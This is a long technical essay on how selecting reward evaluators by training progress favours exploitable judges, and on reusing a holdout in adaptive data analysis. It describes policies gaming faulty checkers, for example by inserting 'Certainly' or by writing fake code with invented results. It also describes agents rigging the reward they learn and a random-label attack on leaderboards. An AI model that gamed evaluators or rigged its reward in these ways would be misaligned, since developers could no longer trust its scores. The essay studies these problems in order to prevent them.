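The strict judge shows more progress when real learning is fast. If p goes from 0.30 to 0.80 and q from 0.10 to 0.15, the strict judge's score rises by 0.50 and the exploitable judge's by 0.46. The strict judge also shows more progress when the exploitable feature was nearly universal before training. If q goes from 0.95 to 1 in the original example, the exploitable judge's score rises by only 0.035 because it starts near its maximum. The rule therefore tends to reject judges that were obviously lax from the start.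 It is most misleading about judges whose mistakes are rare at first but easy to learn, which also look good in an audit before training.

### What makes the cheap feature spread

Under the exploitable judge, an output with the feature always passes, while one without it passes with probability p. Adding the feature therefore raises the chance of passing by 1 − p, which is 0.70 in the example but 0.98 on a hard task where only 2 percent of outputs are good. The incentive to use the feature is strongest where outputs rarely pass without it. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in experiments where the policy could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts failed and it backed off, but hacking later succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

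The policy also has to produce the feature now and then, or training has nothing to reinforce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. With an accurate checker, training raised the share of correct answers from about 0.2 to 0.9. Adding moderate random errors to the checker mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted wrong answers within a set distance of the right one, its false-positive rate approached 1 by about step 50 of 500, and accuracy levelled off below the clean run's. The faulty checker was then passing almost every output, so its average score was higher than the accurate checker's at the end of a full run. A developer comparing the two score curves at step 50 would have seen the faulty checker well ahead.

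They also tried checkers that passed any output containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of otherwise ordinary working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code with a made-up result instead of calculating, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent in the clean run.

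The invented model assumes that the feature is unrelated to quality, but both words are related to it. Egashira and colleagues measured this relationship by averaging the true advantage of all outputs that contained a given trigger, and repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common triggers led to collapse if they tended to appear in worse outputs, and to a plateau if they appeared in better ones. Rare triggers died out unless they appeared in better outputs, in which case they spread because the correct part of the reward reinforced them too. So q′ depends on how common the feature is at the start and on the quality of the outputs it appears in, and an overall error rate measures neither. In another test, they halved the range of accepted wrong answers by accepting errors in only one direction. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the outcome worse, apparently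 because the policy learned to over- or underestimate.

A short trial can also end before exploitation begins. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with eight biases planted in judges, in which policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A 50-step trial would have shown no false rise for any of them. The rule would therefore have given the developer no grounds to favour or reject the biased judge, and any exploitation would have started after the choice was made.

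### Variance and loss as progress statistics

A rule that looks for high reward variance can favor a judge that makes random errors. Suppose a task is so hard that only 2 percent of outputs are correct (p = 0.02). If a strict judge passes only those, the variance of its scores is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. A judge that also passes a random 30 percent of bad outputs has an average score of 0.314 and a variance of 0.314 × 0.686, or about 0.215. In groups of eight outputs, the share of groups that are tied, with every output getting the same score, falls from 85 percent with the strict judge to 5 percent with the lax one. By either measure, the lax judge seems to give a much richer signal.

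The lax judge gives a poorer training signal. The difference between good and bad outputs contributes J²p(1 − p) to the reward variance. With J = 0.7 this is just under 0.01, half the strict judge's figure, and the remaining 0.206 is noise. In groups of eight, the average advantage of a good output over a bad one drops from about 2.6 with the strict judge to about 1.4 with the lax one. Variance added in this way does not speed up learning of the task, even though theory links low reward variance to slow training.

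A variance rule favours judges that wrongly pass answers on hard tasks or wrongly fail them on easy ones, because both errors bring the pass rate closer to one half. DR Tulu's rule similarly favours criteria that about half the answers meet. A variance rule can also favour the exploitable judge. On the same hard task, that judge's variance is 0.10 when 10 percent of outputs carry the feature and peaks at 0.25 when about 50 percent do. The variance then falls, so the rule would eventually drop the judge, but only after the policy had learned to exploit it.

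The training loss, which LASeR uses, penalises noise. With a pass/fail judge, each training pair would consist of an output that passed and one that failed. Under the strict judge, the preferred output is always good and the other always bad, so a policy that learned the difference could bring the preference loss close to zero. Under the random judge with p = 0.30 and a = 0.20, about 32 percent of the pairs contain two bad outputs, one of which passed by luck. On new outputs, the policy cannot predict which one passed, so the average loss on such pairs cannot go below 0.693, the value for a coin flip. The minimum overall loss is therefore about 0.22. On the hard task with 30 percent false passes, the minimum is 0.65, so this judge is among the worst choices by loss but among the best by variance.

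The exploitable judge has no such floor, because it applies its mistaken rule consistently. At the start of the example, bad outputs with the easy feature make up about 19 percent of the outputs it prefers, and by the end they make up 48 percent. An easy feature, like a preference for longer responses, then lowers the loss sooner than learning the task itself would.

| Judge | Rise in its own score | Reward variance on hard tasks | Preference loss on new pairs |
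|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.05 | 0.02 | Can approach 0, but only as the policy learns the task |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.215 | Stays above 0.22, or 0.65 on hard tasks |
| Exploitable | 0.305 | 0.10, then up to 0.25 | Can approach 0, and falls quickly if the feature is easy to learn |
| Favoured judge | Exploitable | Random at first, exploitable later | Exploitable |

The figures for the random judge assume 20 percent false passes in the first column and 30 percent on hard tasks. Measuring progress by loss instead of variance rules out the noisy judge, but can lead to choosing the exploitable one. Nguyen and colleagues present switching between reward models as protection against over-optimising any one of them. That works to the extent that the models make different mistakes and the bandit keeps switching, which is less likely if one model's pairs are especially easy to learn.

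### Why more data does not help

A developer who doubts a ranking may sample more outputs, add prompts or repeat the runs. This reduces sampling noise, the error that comes from estimating an average from a limited number of cases. But the exploitable judge's lead comes from bias, meaning an error that stays the same however many cases the developer collects:

measured rise = true gain + growth in wrongly passed outputs + sampling noise.

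In the worked example this is 0.05 + 0.255 + noise, and only the noise shrinks as the sample grows. If the developer measures each average on 20 outputs, the strict judge comes out ahead by luck about 11 percent of the time. With 100 outputs, that falls to about 0.3 percent, so more data from the same judges makes the wrong choice more likely. The winner's curse, the tendency of the best of several noisy estimates to be too high, is a separate problem that does shrink with larger samples.

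Training for longer doesn't solve the problem either, because the policy may level off or get worse, as it did in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The developer needs information from another source. In the example, 48 percent of the outputs that the exploitable judge passes after training are bad. A reliable grader who checked 20 of them would expect to find about ten bad ones, while a second judge with the same blind spot would find none.

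In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a similar limit on what training can show about a reward. In their example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, which included no lava, so further runs on grass and dirt could not distinguish the two. The researchers conclude that the robot should treat both rewards as equally likely to be what the engineer meant, whichever one she wrote down.

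They also tested a case closer to that of the confident openings, with two sensors that agreed throughout training and disagreed afterwards. A robot that followed the written reward relied on the wrong sensor, while one that allowed for uncertainty about the reward went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Similarly, a developer cannot distinguish a judge that rewards substance from one that rewards confident openings until the policy produces outputs with only one of the two. Training against the exploitable judge produces such outputs, but that judge passes them.

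### Learning a reward while acting on it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a more deliberate way of ending up with an easy reward. They consider an agent that learns which reward function it should maximise while it is acting. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. The agent tries to maximise its expected score under whatever reward function it ends up with.

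Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is banker but only 1 if it is doctor, because success as a doctor is harder to achieve. The researchers define three properties of such a process.

- It is *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities.
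- It is *unriggable* if this average is the same whatever the agent does.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment fix the reward function, so that the agent can discover it but not change it.

For an uninfluenceable process, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ. The history h affects only the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. What the parents would say determines which property the child's question has.

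| What the parents would say | Property | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Independent answers, each equally likely to be banker or doctor | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same with either parent, but when they disagree the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask |

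Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards but not the sides. Each reward remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent does best by swapping them, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

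A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother is certain to say banker, the father is certain to say doctor, and the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the career. The child still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking her is worse by a banker's standards and by a doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that every riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

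They also prove a partial converse to the rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected rewards, and so the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable one. However, that uninfluenceable process may involve strange rewards. In the example where the parents answer independently, the reward when both would say "banker" becomes 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

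Their remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent's interference. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that reward. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. But it gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what people would have written had they never switched it on. Formally, the designer fixes a default policy and uses the reward function that the learning process would have produced under that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

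Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with money for a banker, a stethoscope for a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the true reward was whatever she would say. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy under that reward.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money directly: 9.9 |
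| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
| Always the same | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent can predict the answer but avoids hearing it. Until it asks, its reward is an even mixture of the two, under which the money is worth 4.9.

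### How far the comparison goes

Choosing an evaluator by training progress has the structure of a riggable process. The candidate evaluators are the possible reward functions, the results of the trial runs are the history, and the selection rule is the learning process. If the policy happens to find the easily exploited feature during its trial, the rule picks the exploitable judge, and if it does not, the rule may pick the strict one. The reward therefore depends on the policy's behaviour. The rule also compares a rise of 0.305 on one judge with 0.05 on another as if the numbers measured the same thing, just as the child compares 10 points for banking with 1 point for medicine.

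The comparison fails because an outer rule, not the policy, chooses the evaluator. The child knows how the answer will set the reward and plans accordingly. In an ordinary trial run, the policy gets its advantages from one evaluator and receives no extra reward if that evaluator is later chosen. The results about agents that sacrifice reward to secure an easier goal therefore do not apply directly. The bias towards easy evaluators can still arise, because it does not require the policy to plan.

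An outer rule can still produce behaviour that looks planned. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, trained simple agents in a game where defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. Trained only on their immediate reward, the agents learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves. Their own reward didn't encourage this, but agents that had cooperated in the previous round scored better when the outer rule compared them, so they were more likely to survive.

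A developer who keeps the winning policy along with the winning evaluator does something similar. The rule then also selects policies, favouring those that happen to raise their evaluator's score, by whatever means. Discarding the trial policies and training again from the starting policy would prevent this, though the developer could still choose the wrong evaluator. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not involve a choice between evaluators. Krueger and colleagues tried another defence, moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple games, but not in a simulation of news recommendation.

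For evaluators, the counterfactual remedy would mean choosing a judge using evidence that training cannot affect, such as trusted grades for outputs from the starting policy. But the starting policy may rarely produce the easily produced feature that fools the exploitable judge. In the worked example, that judge wrongly passes only 10 percent of the starting policy's bad outputs, so it would look better than a random judge that passes 20 percent.

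Fixing the standard in advance has another drawback, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine for human preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, a user named Bob at first objects to seeing conspiracy theories but would come to want them after enough exposure. If each action is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, converting him scores -100 at first and then +100 for every later step, so the total is positive over more than two steps. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes this incentive, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule keeps him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. A similar choice arises when a rubric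 changes during training, because scoring by the latest version rewards changes that make it easier to satisfy, while keeping the original preserves its mistakes.

### Candidates with the same best policy

Choosing the fastest reward is much safer when every candidate leads to the same best policy. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. Each time the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it gets a bonus of

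F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. When the bonuses from a whole run are added up with discounting, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot change that number, so the bonus leaves the ranking of policies as it was. For some algorithms, the bonus has exactly the same effect as giving the agent better initial estimates of how valuable each state is.

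Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to a goal. A step closer then adds 1 to the reward and a step back subtracts 1, so going round in a circle adds nothing overall. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that received a bonus for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also prove that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, only bonuses that come from a potential are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

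If the candidate rewards are the true reward plus different potential-based bonuses, even the rise in a candidate's own total score is a fair statistic. Each total differs from the true one by a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the constant cancels and Sₖ equals Gₖ. This is of limited use for language models. When the evaluator scores only complete outputs, the prompt is the starting state and the finished output is the final one, so the bonus reduces to a constant for each prompt, which group normalisation removes anyway. The bonuses could only speed up training if the evaluator also scored partial outputs.

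In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) search for rewards that train an agent quickly, but only among rewards they know to be correct. They start with a target policy and call a reward correct if its best policy is the target. In a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, they generated about 10 million random rewards, of which about 5,000 were correct. They trained an agent with each correct reward for 10,000 steps and counted how often its preferred action matched the target policy. The counts varied widely, so the choice of reward could speed up learning without changing the goal. They used this count instead of the reward earned because an agent does not necessarily learn the target policy any better from a reward function that gives higher numbers everywhere.

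They then designed rewards for fast learning directly. Their method searches for rewards between −1 and 1 that make the target action better than every alternative in every state, by as large a margin as possible. The target action must also remain best for an agent that looks less far ahead, which makes the target easier to learn. For the grid, the usual reward is −0.04 per step, +1 at the goal and −1 in the lava. The method changed the step reward to about −0.022 and the goal reward to about +0.61, and the number of correct choices in 100,000 steps rose from 83,666 to 88,364.

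More frequent rewards did not always help. On a path of 60 states, learning was slower with the same small advantage at every intermediate milestone than with no milestone rewards, but faster with rewards that grew towards the goal. Sowerby and colleagues also tested a reward that had a different value in every state but almost no margin between the best action and the next best. It performed much worse than their optimised version.

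This approach is safe because it requires the reward to be correct. The researchers could check this because they already knew the target policy, but developers who train a language model on open-ended tasks have no such policy to compare with. In the grid, only about one random reward in 2,000 was correct, so searching for speed without that requirement would have meant choosing almost entirely among incorrect rewards.

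## What adaptive data analysis proves about reusing a holdout

Developers who have no known target policy can still check an evaluator against a holdout, a set of data or judgements that they keep out of training. Suppose they reserve 2,000 prompts and have people grade a policy's answers from 0 to 1. The average grade estimates the policy's reference reward, and if the developers look at it only once, they can use ordinary statistics to estimate how far off it may be. In practice they look again after every change of evaluator and use what they see to decide what to try next. The policy can then become fitted to the reserved prompts even though it never trains on them. Statisticians have known of this effect for decades, and since 2014 computer scientists have worked out how much harm it can do and how to limit it.

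### Freedman's paradox

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers. He used regression, which predicts one variable from a weighted sum of others, to predict one column from the other 50. He then ran a second regression on the same rows, using only the columns that had looked useful in the first. Alexej (2017) repeated the simulation 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox*, keeping every column with a p-value below 0.25. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real relationship.

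| Average over 1,000 repetitions | All 50 columns | Selected columns only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the whole regression | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The F statistic compares the variation each column explains with the variation left over, and is close to 1 for pure noise. About a quarter of the 50 columns pass the first test by chance. These 12 or 13 columns account for more than half of the variation that all 50 explained, so each one appears to explain a lot. The second test assumes Freedman chose them before seeing the data, so the result is significant even though there is no real relationship.

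Confidence intervals fail in the same way. In *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010) generated 40 rows of 20 random columns and let a standard procedure choose columns by their p-values. The 95 percent intervals contained the true effect, which was zero, only 41.9 percent of the time. With a stricter p-value threshold of 0.05, that figure falls to zero, because a column then enters the model only if its interval excludes zero. In another test, one column had a small true effect of 0.05, and its average estimate after selection was 0.168.

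Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that standard significance levels don't account for the many analyses a researcher could have run or left out. A holdout has the same weakness if researchers use its results to help decide what to test on it next.

### A sequence of questions about one sample

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes this problem in a general form. The holdout consists of n items drawn independently from an unknown distribution. A question is a function φ that assigns each item a number from 0 to 1. If the items are prompts, for example, φ could be the grade people would give a particular policy's answer to each prompt. The true answer to a question is the average of φ over the distribution, which the holdout average estimates. An analyst, who may be a person or a program, asks questions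 one at a time and uses the answers so far to choose the next question.

For a question chosen before anyone looks at the holdout, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error:

P(|holdout average − true average| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nτ²).

With m such questions, the chance that any answer is off by more than τ is at most m times the bound for one question. That bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, so a holdout can answer exponentially many questions if the analyst fixes them all in advance. The inequality does not apply to a question that depends on earlier answers, because such a question also depends on the holdout.

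*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) shows with an example that even one adaptive question can get a badly wrong answer. Suppose an analyst has 500 features that are unrelated to a label, and a holdout of 2,000 items. The analyst first asks how strongly each feature correlates with the label. By chance, the answers are typically about 0.02 in size, some positive and some negative. The analyst then adds the features together, reversing the sign of those with a negative correlation. The chance correlations are now all positive, so they add up, and the combined feature has a correlation of about 0.4 with the label on this holdout, although the true correlation is zero.

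A developer could make the same mistake with a rubric by testing 50 small edits one at a time and combining all those that seemed to raise the holdout average. Even if none of the edits makes a real difference, their chance gains may add up to an apparent improvement when the developer tests the combined rubric on the same prompts.

### Counting the possible histories

The simplest protection is to limit how many different outcomes looking at the holdout can lead to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states this as a bound based on description length. Suppose the earlier steps of an analysis can end in only N different ways, and that for each ending taken on its own, the next estimate is badly wrong with probability at most β. Then the estimate the analyst actually asks for is badly wrong with probability at most Nβ. The proof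 adds up the N probabilities, which is enough because the analyst's question must be one of the N possible ones, however cleverly the analyst chooses it.

To apply this to reward selection, suppose a developer has 8 evaluators and 2,000 reserved prompts. At each of 20 points in training, the developer trains a copy of the current policy against each evaluator, has people grade the copies' answers to the reserved prompts, and continues with one copy. There are 8²⁰ possible histories, or about 10¹⁸, and each leads to one final policy. More generally, with c choices among K evaluators and a permitted failure probability of δ, Hoeffding's inequality and the counting argument give an error of

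τ = √[(ln(2/δ) + c ln K) / 2n].

With K = 8, n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives the following limits.

| Choices made with the holdout | Error in the final policy's average grade, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| None, with the policy fixed in advance | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.230 |

The error grows slowly even with this many histories because the formula uses only the logarithm of their number. Even so, an error of 0.106 is too large to confirm a true gain of 0.05, like the strict judge's in the earlier example. Reducing the error back to 0.030 after 20 choices would take about 24,500 prompts. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error may be much smaller.

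The developer could avoid reuse by dividing the prompts into 20 groups of 100 and using a new group for each choice. With separate groups, the error limit that covers the grades of all 160 trained copies at once is 0.209, compared with 0.107 when the developer reuses all 2,000 prompts. Reuse is therefore the better option here, despite the penalty for adaptive choice.

The calculation assumes that the holdout affects training only through those 20 choices. If the developer also reads the graded answers and rewrites a rubric in response, each choice has far more than eight possible outcomes. Using the holdout to pick one of ten stopping points each time is a smaller departure, but it still raises the number of options per choice to 80 and the error limit to 0.151. The calculation also requires that the evaluators, or the procedure that generates them, and the random seeds used in training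 don't otherwise depend on the holdout.

Reusing prompts saves money only if the main expense is tied to the prompt, such as paying a specialist to write a reference answer. If people have to grade every new policy's answers anyway, new prompts may cost little more, and drawing new ones for every comparison removes the problem.

### How noise limits overfitting

Counting works poorly when the analyst sees averages to several decimal places and may respond to them in any way. For that case, Dwork and colleagues used differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any single item in its data changes the probability of every possible output by a factor of at most e^ε.

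Privacy limits overfitting because a question can only be fitted to the holdout if it depends on the particular prompts there. If one held-out prompt were replaced with a new one from the same distribution, a private procedure would barely change the probabilities of the analyst's next question. That question should therefore give a held-out prompt nearly the same average grade as a new one. The two expected grades differ by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.05 and the expected grade on a new prompt is 0.60, the expected grade on a held-out prompt is at most 0.631.

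The usual way to make an average private is to add random noise. With 2,000 items, changing one grade moves the average by at most 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 0.01, hides that change well enough to give ε = 0.05. Two properties make this useful for adaptive analysis. Anything computed from private answers is equally private, so nobody needs to know how the analyst chooses questions. The values of ε for successive answers also add up at worst, so the total risk stays limited as long as there aren't too many answers.

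Dwork and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a single run. If the whole procedure that leads to a question has an ε of at most τ, the probability that the holdout average exceeds the true average by τ or more is at most 3 exp(−τ²n). For τ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, this bound is 0.02, but a single answer with noise of size 0.01 uses up the allowed ε of 0.05. Noise works much better with larger holdouts. With 20,000 items, the analyst could get 20 answers with noise of size 0.02.

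For long sequences of answers, a more careful calculation shows the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. In their 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues used this to show that a holdout of n items can answer about n² adaptive questions if noise is added to the answers, while exact averages can fail after about n questions. They also found a method that handles exponentially many questions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features in the data.

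### The reusable holdout

The 2015 paper presents a more practical algorithm, Thresholdout. It keeps the holdout hidden from the analyst, who can use a separate training set freely. Its parameters are a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each question, it takes these steps:

1. If the budget has run out, it stops answering.
2. It computes the question's average on the training set and on the holdout.
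3. If the two averages differ by less than T plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.

In step 3 the analyst learns only that the two averages are close, since the training average was already available. The algorithm releases a holdout figure only when the analyst has overfitted to the training set, and only these cases use up the budget. The threshold needs noise because an exact threshold would reveal exactly which questions fall on either side of it. The analyst can therefore ask a number of questions exponential in n, provided that fewer than about n² of them reveal overfitting.

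Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data with 10,000 items in the training set, 10,000 in the holdout and 10,000 features per item. The features and labels were random and unrelated, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. The analyst measured each feature's correlation with the label on both sets and kept features whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least 0.01 in size. The classifier then predicted the label by a vote among the k remaining features with the strongest training correlations.

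With an ordinary holdout and k = 500, the classifier appeared to be more than 63 percent accurate on both sets. About 500 of the 10,000 features pass the filter by chance, and their average correlation on the holdout is about 0.015. The combined votes of 500 such features favor the correct label by about 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the total favors the correct label about 63 percent of the time. Because the holdout had been used to choose the features, testing on it could no longer show that they were worthless.

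The researchers then repeated the experiment using Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04. For nearly all the random features, the training and holdout correlations differed by less than 0.04, so the algorithm mostly returned training values and revealed little about the holdout. Its estimates of the classifier's accuracy were valid, though they could be off by up to 0.04 when the training and holdout accuracies were within 0.04 of each other. The results were averaged over 100 runs.

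Another experiment tested whether Thresholdout would hide real patterns, using data in which 20 of the features were slightly related to the label. A classifier using exactly those 20 would be right about 61 percent of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst found a good classifier and did not overfit to the holdout.

### Reporting only improvements, or only yes and no

A holdout can also reveal less if it is used to answer a narrower question. In a machine learning competition, for instance, participants submit predictions for hidden labels and see their score on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements. If a submission beats the participant's best reported score by more than a fixed step η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the best reported score.

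This works because it limits the number of possible histories. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a participant can see at most about 1/η improvements. The whole history is determined by which submissions brought improvements and what the new scores were, so far fewer histories are possible than if every submission received its own score. With k submissions and the right step size η, the error is at most on the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3).

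Blum and Hardt also constructed an attack on ordinary leaderboards. A participant submits many sets of random labels, keeps those that score at least 50 percent, and combines them by majority vote. In a simulation with 4,000 public labels, this strongly inflated the score on an ordinary leaderboard, although the final submission did no better than chance on other data. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from luck alone, even against a version of the attack designed for it.

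The simulation used a variant that needs no fixed step. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item and requires the average improvement to exceed s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. With 2,000 prompts and s = 0.4, a new policy would have to beat the previous best by about 0.009. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because its usual statistical justification fails for adaptive submissions. They add that people who use a holdout only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats the previous best are effectively following the Ladder, which may explain why reuse sometimes does little damage.

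*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the Ladder algorithm and improved its error from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as much data instead of 8 times. For a question fixed in advance, it takes 4 times as much. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, for a participant with M accounts, the amount of data sufficient to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to M. The same concern would apply to several teams that share results from one holdout.

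Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout reveals even less. The analyst submits a hypothesis with a test and learns only whether the hypothesis passed. Each test passes a false hypothesis with probability at most p. If the analyst tests up to s hypotheses and stops after k have passed, the probability of accepting any false hypothesis is at most sᵏp.

The bound is small when few hypotheses pass because a "no" reveals so little about the holdout. An analyst who expects every answer to be "no" could list all the hypotheses in advance, so the choice of hypotheses doesn't depend on the holdout until a "yes" makes the analyst depart from that list.

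Suppose a developer wants to know whether training against a new evaluator raises a policy's reference reward. The test passes if the new policy's average grade on 2,000 prompts exceeds the starting policy's by at least a set margin. Hoeffding's inequality gives these margins for keeping the chance of a false acceptance below 5 percent.

| Comparisons allowed | Acceptances before stopping | Required margin |
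|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.055 |
| 160 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 160 | 3 | 0.135 |
| 160 | 20 | 0.323 |

The method therefore suits a developer who tries many evaluators but adopts only one or two. It is less suitable for a rubric that changes throughout training, because every accepted change counts towards k.

### Lower bounds and loose constants

No efficient method can do much better than adding noise to its answers if it has to give an accurate average for every question. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that, with a holdout of n examples, any efficient method fails on some sequence of roughly n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this to the order of n², which is about how many questions adding noise can answer accurately. Both results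 require data with enough features. They also assume that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptography does. When the number of features is also of the order of n², Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for a method with unlimited computing power.

The proofs construct an analyst who knows the true distribution and uses the answers to earlier questions to work out which items are in the holdout. The questions rely on fingerprinting codes, which can be used to trace pirated copies of a film to the customers who leaked them. Encryption hides the parts of each question that would help the method answering it give a better answer. Once the analyst has identified nearly all the holdout items, they can easily ask a question on which those items are unrepresentative of the distribution.

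| What the analyst learns | Questions that n items can support |
|---|---|
| Exact averages, with all questions fixed in advance | Exponentially many |
| Exact averages, with adaptive questions | About n |
| Averages with noise | About n² |
| Thresholdout's answers | Exponentially many, with fewer than about n² revealing overfitting |
| The best score so far, from the Ladder | Exponentially many |
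| Yes or no, from the Generic Holdout | Exponentially many, if only a few hypotheses pass |

The last three methods avoid the lower bounds because they don't estimate every average from the holdout. For 2,000 prompts, n² is 4 million, so a person who makes 20 choices is far below the limit. A program that consulted the holdout at every training step would use far more questions, but they would not normally be designed to reconstruct the data.

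In practice, the constants in the guarantees matter more. For 160 questions, a budget of 20 and an error of 0.1 at 95 percent confidence, Thresholdout's theorem requires about 29 million holdout items. The counting argument requires fewer than 2,300 for the 160 policies in the earlier example, because it takes into account that the developer makes only 20 choices among eight options. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and say the theoretical values are not meant for direct use. The Ladder's theorem is less extreme, but for 160 submissions and 2,000 items it guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.26, even with the best step.

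*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers et al., 2020) found that worst-case guarantees are often no better than those from splitting the data and using a fresh piece for each question. The paper tightened the guarantees for Gaussian noise, but even these beat splitting only with large datasets and many questions. This is partly because the guarantees must hold against an analyst who is deliberately trying to overfit.

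Their alternative, Guess and Check, divides the data into two parts. Any method can use the first part to propose an answer and a margin of error, even if the method has no useful guarantee of its own. The algorithm then checks the proposal against the second part and releases it if the two are close enough. Otherwise, it releases a rounded average from the second part and makes later checks stricter, because this answer has revealed something about the data. The guarantee comes from counting possible histories, so it stays strong while failed checks are rare.

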